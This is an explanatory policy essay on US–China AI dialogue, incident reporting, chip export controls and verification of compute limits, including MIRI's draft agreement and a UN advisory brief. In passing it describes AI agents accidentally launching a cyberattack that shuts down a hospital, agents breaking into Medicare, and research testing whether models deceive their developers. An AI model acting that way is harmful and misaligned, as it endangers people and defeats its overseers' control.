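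An AI incident could easily look like an attack. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, warns that one country could mistake a malfunction in another's AI for a deliberate act. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives VOA the example of an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American company's AI agents did this in China, a prompt message might prevent retaliation.

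For China to receive a warning, the company would have to notice what its AI agents had done and tell the American government, which would have to decide that the incident was serious enough to pass on. If the chances of these steps were 80%, 80% and 70%, China would be warned only about 45% of the time, so not receiving a warning would be weak evidence that nothing had happened.

Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify for disclosure or what each side would disclose. Paul Triolo, a China and technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, says both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, then a common threshold for reporting and probably dedicated technical staff. American state laws might not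 require a developer to report a break-in like the one at Medicare, which OpenAI was slow to disclose even to an American ally.

A government that received a warning could check part of it. If the message listed the times of the break-in and the passwords the agents had used, Chinese investigators could compare these with the hospital's records, much as OpenAI and Hugging Face matched theirs. This would help confirm where the attack came from, but it would not show that the attack was an accident, because a state that had ordered it could send the same details and an apology. Stronger evidence of an accident, such as the instructions the agents received, might also reveal what the model can do. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

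Governments can easily abandon even a channel that works. War on the Rocks gives the example of Russia, which announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under a European confidence-building agreement. But a withdrawal might also be an early sign of trouble. If two governments had exchanged warnings for years and one suddenly stopped, the other would have reason to ask why.

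### How much more could they agree?

Analysts disagree about whether the talks should aim for limits on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to share methods for assessing and reducing a short list of risks, without either side making its actions conditional on the other's. They would consider red lines only after confidence-building had restored a minimum of trust. Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines sooner, for example on AI-enabled cyberattacks and the theft of models. A red line is more useful than a general exchange of views if a government learns from it which acts its rival would treat as dangerous, but agreeing on one doesn't settle how anyone would know who had crossed it.

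Chris McGuire, who worked at the National Security Council under Biden, has argued that the United States should seek agreements that constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, its own. After the September summit, he said that its limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He thinks the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. His call for agreements is consistent with his assessment of the summit if he means that Washington should want more than it can get.

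Chinese experts tend to emphasise reciprocity. Xiao considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommends narrower work, including joint or parallel exercises and common terms for describing risks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai would accept exchanges on incident reporting and model testing, but says that China will not be "folded passively" into rules that the United States defines alone. She also warns that the more each country seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become. *China-US launch AI dialogue* notes that such experts do not speak for the government, although they help shape the debate in China.

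Amodo argues for verification because neither country should have to trust the other naively, and the same argument applies against relying on promises. It is strongest for a binding limit on training, where a state that complied could unknowingly fall behind one that secretly violated the limit. It is weaker for a hotline, because a state that receives no warnings is no worse off than before, as long as it does not take their absence as evidence of safety. An unverified pledge can do harm if it persuades a government to take fewer precautions. For example, defence planners who believed the military pledge might stop preparing for fast autonomous attacks.

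The Caixin commentary proposes discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Outsiders could check some of the results. Chinese companies publish most of their models openly, so American researchers can download them and test their safeguards. Chinese researchers have less access to the leading American models. MacCarthy and Schonander write that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong cyberattack abilities, and that in July the American government still restricted its successor, Mythos 5, to approved American users. The United States could therefore check compliance with a common rule more easily than China could, which is the sort of imbalance Cai objects to. Testing a released model also would not show whether its developer had run the required tests before release.

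### Chip rules as an answer to distrust

The United States relies on promises for the military use of AI, but it controls access to the chips that train AI through export rules. The Commerce Department tightened these rules on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Tseng (2026) writes in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that the change targets companies based in China and other countries of concern that gain access to advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Otherwise, a Chinese company could rent computing power abroad without importing any chips. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's best chip, remained the most advanced that Chinese buyers could get with a licence.

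Export controls are a response to distrust that requires neither inspections in China nor any belief about Chinese goals, because a developer without enough chips cannot train a very large model, whatever it has promised. But exporters still have to check who is buying, and the operator of a data centre in a third country has to establish whether a small firm renting 5,000 chips is acting for a Chinese company. American officials can demand these checks as a condition of selling the chips, without Beijing's consent.

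The Chinese foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rules. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published four days before the rules, had already called it contradictory for Washington to promote cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. The two policies are compatible in principle, because rivals can compete over chips and still want to avoid an accidental war. McGuire wants tighter controls and says they would not rule out cooperation on safety. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the two subjects in separate talks. That may be difficult, since China raised the restrictions at the Geneva meeting and the first AI dialogue took place within trade negotiations.

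The controls could also make a future agreement harder to verify. A Chinese official who sees chips treated as a weapon may suspect that a proposal to register and locate every chip is meant to find more targets for sanctions. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s as it tries to build its own chips, and that it is probably many years behind. If China succeeds, nobody will be able to track its chips from the factory without its cooperation.

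## Which institutions could build and run verification

Inspectors could track Chinese-made chips from the factory only if the Chinese government let them in, and it would first want to know who employed them. Verification involves developing the tools, operating them, and judging what they show, and one organisation need not do all three.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that counters and power meters leave 4 × 10²⁵ operations unexplained at a data centre. Engineers designed the instruments and inspectors read them, but someone still has to judge whether the chips stood idle or the developer broke the limit. Each role could be abused in a different way. An engineer could hide a spying function in the equipment, an inspector could steal the inspected side's secrets, and a judge could excuse an ally or wrongly accuse a rival.

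Splitting the work of verification among several institutions limits the damage that any one dishonest organisation can do, and it widens the choice of institutions. China would be very unlikely to let an American intelligence agency decide whether it had kept a treaty, but it might accept a power meter designed at an American university if Chinese engineers could take it apart. Scher notes that who inspects affects both how politically acceptable a check is and how much it endangers security.

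### The candidates

The table rates six kinds of organisation on what the jobs require. The ratings are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Candidate | Access | Technical skill | Independence | Keeping secrets | Acceptable to a rival state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers and cloud providers | Good, to their own products | High | Low, since developers are their customers | Good against ordinary thieves | Low |
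| Evaluators and auditors | By invitation or contract | High on models, lower on hardware | Mixed | Doubtful against foreign spies | Low alone, better in mixed teams |
| Government institutes | Mostly voluntary | High on models | Good towards companies, none towards their own state | Good | Low as judges, fair as counterparts |
| Intelligence agencies | Uninvited | High at finding sites | None towards their own state | High | Never as a neutral party |
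| Universities and non-profits | Little | High for designs and prototypes | Fairly good | Weak | Fair, if they publish their designs |
| International body | Whatever states grant | None yet | Depends on who controls it | Untested | Highest |

Chipmakers have no mandate to check whether anyone keeps their promises, but they have built more of the equipment for doing so than anyone else. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already include confidential computing, which can support checks on less sensitive work at a limited scale. However, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks industry is unlikely to reach the level of security that states demand in arms control. Ordinary customers want protection from hackers, while chips used to verify a treaty must resist the government of the country where they are located.

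Chipmakers also answer to their home governments. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged hidden functions in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained hidden functions.

Independent evaluators know more about models than about hardware. METR measures what models can do, Redwood studies how to control them, and Apollo Research tests whether they deceive their developers. AVERI works on standards for audits. This work has little in common with checking a chip for tampering, and all of these groups depend on a developer for access. But demand for auditors is rising quickly. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the six companies behind the White House Accord agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. That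 leaves them little time to look beyond firms they already know.

Government institutes have more protection from commercial pressure. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government launched in 2023 with an initial £100 million. It tests models and has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models, including Chinese ones. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which writes the chip export rules, so Chinese officials would have reason to suspect that it would use data about their chips for more than a treaty. Both institutes belong to an international network, formed in 2024, that does not include China. China's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, brings together existing universities and research institutes.

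Close ties among allies give the institutes better information but make the institutes less acceptable to rivals. Britain and Canada renewed a partnership in the autumn of 2026 under which they will explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* shows that they will also pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States. China could not treat either country's institute as neutral, but it could still let a British or American team work beside a Chinese one, much as Argentina and Brazil use paired inspectors.

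Intelligence agencies already do all three jobs for their own governments. They are best placed to find a hidden data centre, but they often cannot show their evidence without revealing how they got it. This is partly why the argument over Russia's 9M729 missile lasted five years.

Universities and non-profits have produced most of the published designs. They can share their work with foreign engineers more freely than an intelligence agency can, but they have few facilities secure enough to hold a valuable model. Some also have a stated policy goal. Researchers at MIRI, for example, want to halt the race to superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task), and a company that failed a test MIRI designed would cite that goal to dispute the result.

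#### Why no international body does this yet

The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI with 40 experts from every region, but The Next Web (2026) reports that the panel only assesses evidence and cannot set or enforce rules. The panel warned that poorer countries may be unable to inspect or audit the systems they depend on.

Ansari describes a plan by Haydn Belfield for four linked institutions: domestic rules tied to compute, an agency modelled on the IAEA, a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an American-led partnership to develop frontier AI. China might doubt that the agency was neutral if the same plan included an American-led developer. Ansari's more basic objection is that the international proposals he reviewed all depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as chips that reliably count their own operations.

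Another proposal, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) attributes to Robinson, is for the United Nations to convene an agency by 2028, starting with US-China talks. The paper warns that AI may change faster than diplomats can negotiate and that the industry may capture its regulator. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds similar doubts in the literature, and a prediction that several overlapping institutions will emerge instead of a single "IAEA for AI". That arrangement would be untidy, but the institutions could divide the three jobs among them.

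### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists four routes to verification: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that produces evidence of how it is used, and protection for whistleblowers. The board is a group of independent scientists who advise the UN, and the brief does not necessarily represent the UN's position.

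The scientists concentrate on compute because outsiders can detect, measure and withhold it. Their simplest scheme relies on cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Before training a very capable model, a developer would notify its government or a designated international body. The cloud company would confirm that the notification existed before switching on the chips. Smaller users would notice no change. Governments could later turn the scheme into a licensing system, in which only registered developers from participating countries could rent large clusters. The scientists compare the cloud companies' role to airlines checking passenger lists and banks checking customers' identities.

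Under this design, companies that already have access would run verification, so it could start without new chips. But a cloud company can confirm that a developer filed a notice without knowing whether the notice is true. Some large developers, such as Google, also own their data centres and would be confirming their own notices. The scientists acknowledge that a developer could rent chips in a country outside the scheme.

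For verification between rivals, some scientists suggest building the checks into hardware, which is most useful when the parties cannot find an auditor they all trust. The options include power meters, network monitors, new chips and neutral data centres. Because new chips would take years to spread, the scientists would begin with self-reporting and cryptographic records.

The most optimistic expert estimate was that the hardware could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic was that this could not be done at all. The UN Scientific Advisory Board left politics aside and did not say which body should receive the notifications or judge disputes. The Board's agreement with the engineering studies is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Baker, Brundage, Scher and two of the Oxford report's authors took part in its expert roundtable.

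### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days.

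An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the coalition. It would appoint the director of a Coalition Technical Body for a four-year term.

| Job | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Developing tools | The Technical Body would lead the research, with support from member states |
| Operating them | The Technical Body would coordinate, while states supplied inspectors and intelligence |
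| Judging the results | The United States and China would each assess compliance, and the Council would rule on violations |

A developer that wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations would report its code, data and expected compute to the Technical Body. Inspectors representing the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, on site, and either country's inspectors could refuse. The inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. The Technical Body would pass everything it learned to both governments.

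An earlier version gave a central authority much more of this work. The change is sensible, since neither government would probably rely on an official in a third country for its security. The later draft requires the United States and China to agree on what inspectors may see, but not to trust the same person to interpret it.

The Council's voting rules are a serious weakness. A member that suspected a hidden site could ask for an inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call. But the Council would need consensus to make that call, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, though refusing would at least alert the other side. The Soviet Union's veto in the Security Council similarly weakened the Biological Weapons Convention.

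The draft backs its voting rules with the threat of force. Members may respond to a dangerous project with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would not have to enforce the ban against non-members, but would have to help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against them. In the most serious cases, a government would therefore act on its own judgement, and the Council would review the action.

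Countries outside the Council would have less say. They would have to declare their chips and admit inspectors, but the Council could ignore amendments they proposed and would decide whether they could join. Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council could act faster and would better reflect who holds power over AI. A country asked to give up its own AI projects might want more say in return.

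### If nobody can check the chips, switch them off

The draft allows verification to begin with imperfect tools. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to declared chips. If the Technical Body decided that its methods could not rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors or approved instruments would then confirm that the chips stayed off, which is far easier than finding out what running chips are doing.

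At some sites, replacing fast network cables with slow ones may make large training runs impractical while still letting the data centre serve customers. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than answering users did.

This interim period could last for years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that ideal on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might be possible within months. They knew of no significant progress in the year or so since that estimate. They hope engineers could add controls to existing chips in one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

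At the 2025 price, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, and AI chips typically have a working life of only a few years, so leaving them idle would be expensive. Owners would have a strong reason to help finish the tools, but also to press the Technical Body to approve them before they were ready.

Staffing would be difficult too. Keeping one person on site around the clock takes about five full-time staff. If the United States and China each insisted on a permanent inspector at 1,000 data centres, they would need about 10,000 people between them. The IAEA uses about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to help it cover more than 700 nuclear facilities, which suggests an AI agreement would also have to rely heavily on instruments.

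The rule might also fail against the two countries that matter most. As drafted, each Council member could veto the Technical Body's decisions, apparently including an order to switch off that member's own chips. Military and intelligence sites could get less physical inspection and more automated checks, although a government that wanted to cheat would probably use such a site. Scher and colleagues accept that unequal treatment might look unfair, but argue that less invasive checks at sensitive sites would make the agreement more acceptable.

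A government could also expel the inspectors and turn its switched-off chips back on, leaving others little time to react. If everyone destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips because existing AI is useful and they expect monitoring to work.

In August 2025, the draft by Scher and colleagues assumed that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on catching new training. That assumption has become harder to defend. By September 2026, Amodei was calling for a slowdown partly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. If a permitted model can do forbidden research, inspectors have to know what running chips are working on, and they can't learn that by requiring slow cables. Far more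 chips might then have to be shut down.

### Why each side would suspect the other's tools

An instrument built by the inspecting government could transmit secrets from the building or report violations that never happened. If the inspected government builds it instead, the inspectors have to worry that it will miss violations. The UN's advisers therefore want several countries to audit both the hardware and the software for hidden functions.

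Open designs can help the host detect hidden hardware in the inspecting side's devices. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use a published design and that the host check some of the devices against it. If the inspecting side delivers 40 meters and 4 of them contain hidden transmitters, a host that takes apart 10 at random has about a 70% chance of opening at least one of the four. Its engineers might still fail to recognise the transmitter.

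Openness also makes it easier for a would-be cheater to study the device. The design therefore has to stay secure even against someone who knows exactly how it works. This is harder than relying on secrecy but safer over a long agreement.

With parallel construction, each side builds its own instrument to an agreed specification, and both instruments measure the same thing. If an American meter and a Chinese meter on one power line record 40 and 25 megawatts, inspectors know that something is wrong, even if they don't yet know which meter is at fault. The readings are useful even if neither country trusts the other's factory. The host still has to admit a foreign device, so it would want to control everything the device sends out. Parallel work also costs more, and two teams that follow the same standard may make the same mistake.

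Some checks need equipment that the parties share, such as a neutral data centre. American and Chinese engineers would then have to work together for years, and American export rules could hinder them. The rules treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreign person as an export, even inside the United States, so an American laboratory might need a licence to explain a chip's security features to a Chinese colleague. Governments could write an exception for verification research, which would be an easy way to show they are serious.

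### Who pays, and for what

Most of the money in 2026 went to related work. Developers paid for some of their own evaluations, as Anthropic did with its first embedded evaluator, and governments funded their own institutes. METR, Redwood and MIRI are non-profits that rely largely on donations.

Nvidia made one of the larger commitments, promising British researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* reports that it will support research on the safety of AI agents, including work at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. That research may make agents safer, but it will not show one state how another is using its chips. Although the gift is computing time rather than cash, its value of $50 million a year is comparable to the most optimistic cost estimate the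 UN's advisers heard for the entire hardware scheme.

People who disagree about slowing AI down can still agree to pay for verification. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, say they are unsure whether the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh its harms. They still want the United States to speed up work on verification, so that governments that distrust each other could make an agreement if they needed one. Building the tools early risks wasting some money, but a government that needs them before they exist may have to wait for years. Scher and colleagues would fund their Technical Body through contributions from Council members, but they give no budget, and the body could not start work until states had signed.

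Operation is the most neglected of the three jobs. Researchers are developing designs, and intelligence agencies already judge what rivals are doing, but no organisation has publicly taken on running compute checks at a working data centre for a rival state, even as a trial. Britain's confidential-computing pilot involved a company and a friendly government, and METR and Redwood came to OpenAI at the company's invitation.

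The United States and China could test verification methods without involving secrets. MIRI's draft describes a possible sequence in which they begin early research, encourage prototypes, and test methods together before accepting limits. A first trial could use one university cluster in each country to run models that anyone can download. Visiting engineers would install the meters and try to learn more than the agreement allowed, while their hosts tried to hide a training run. Even a failed trial would produce figures for missed violations and false alarms, which Ansari could not find for power monitoring.
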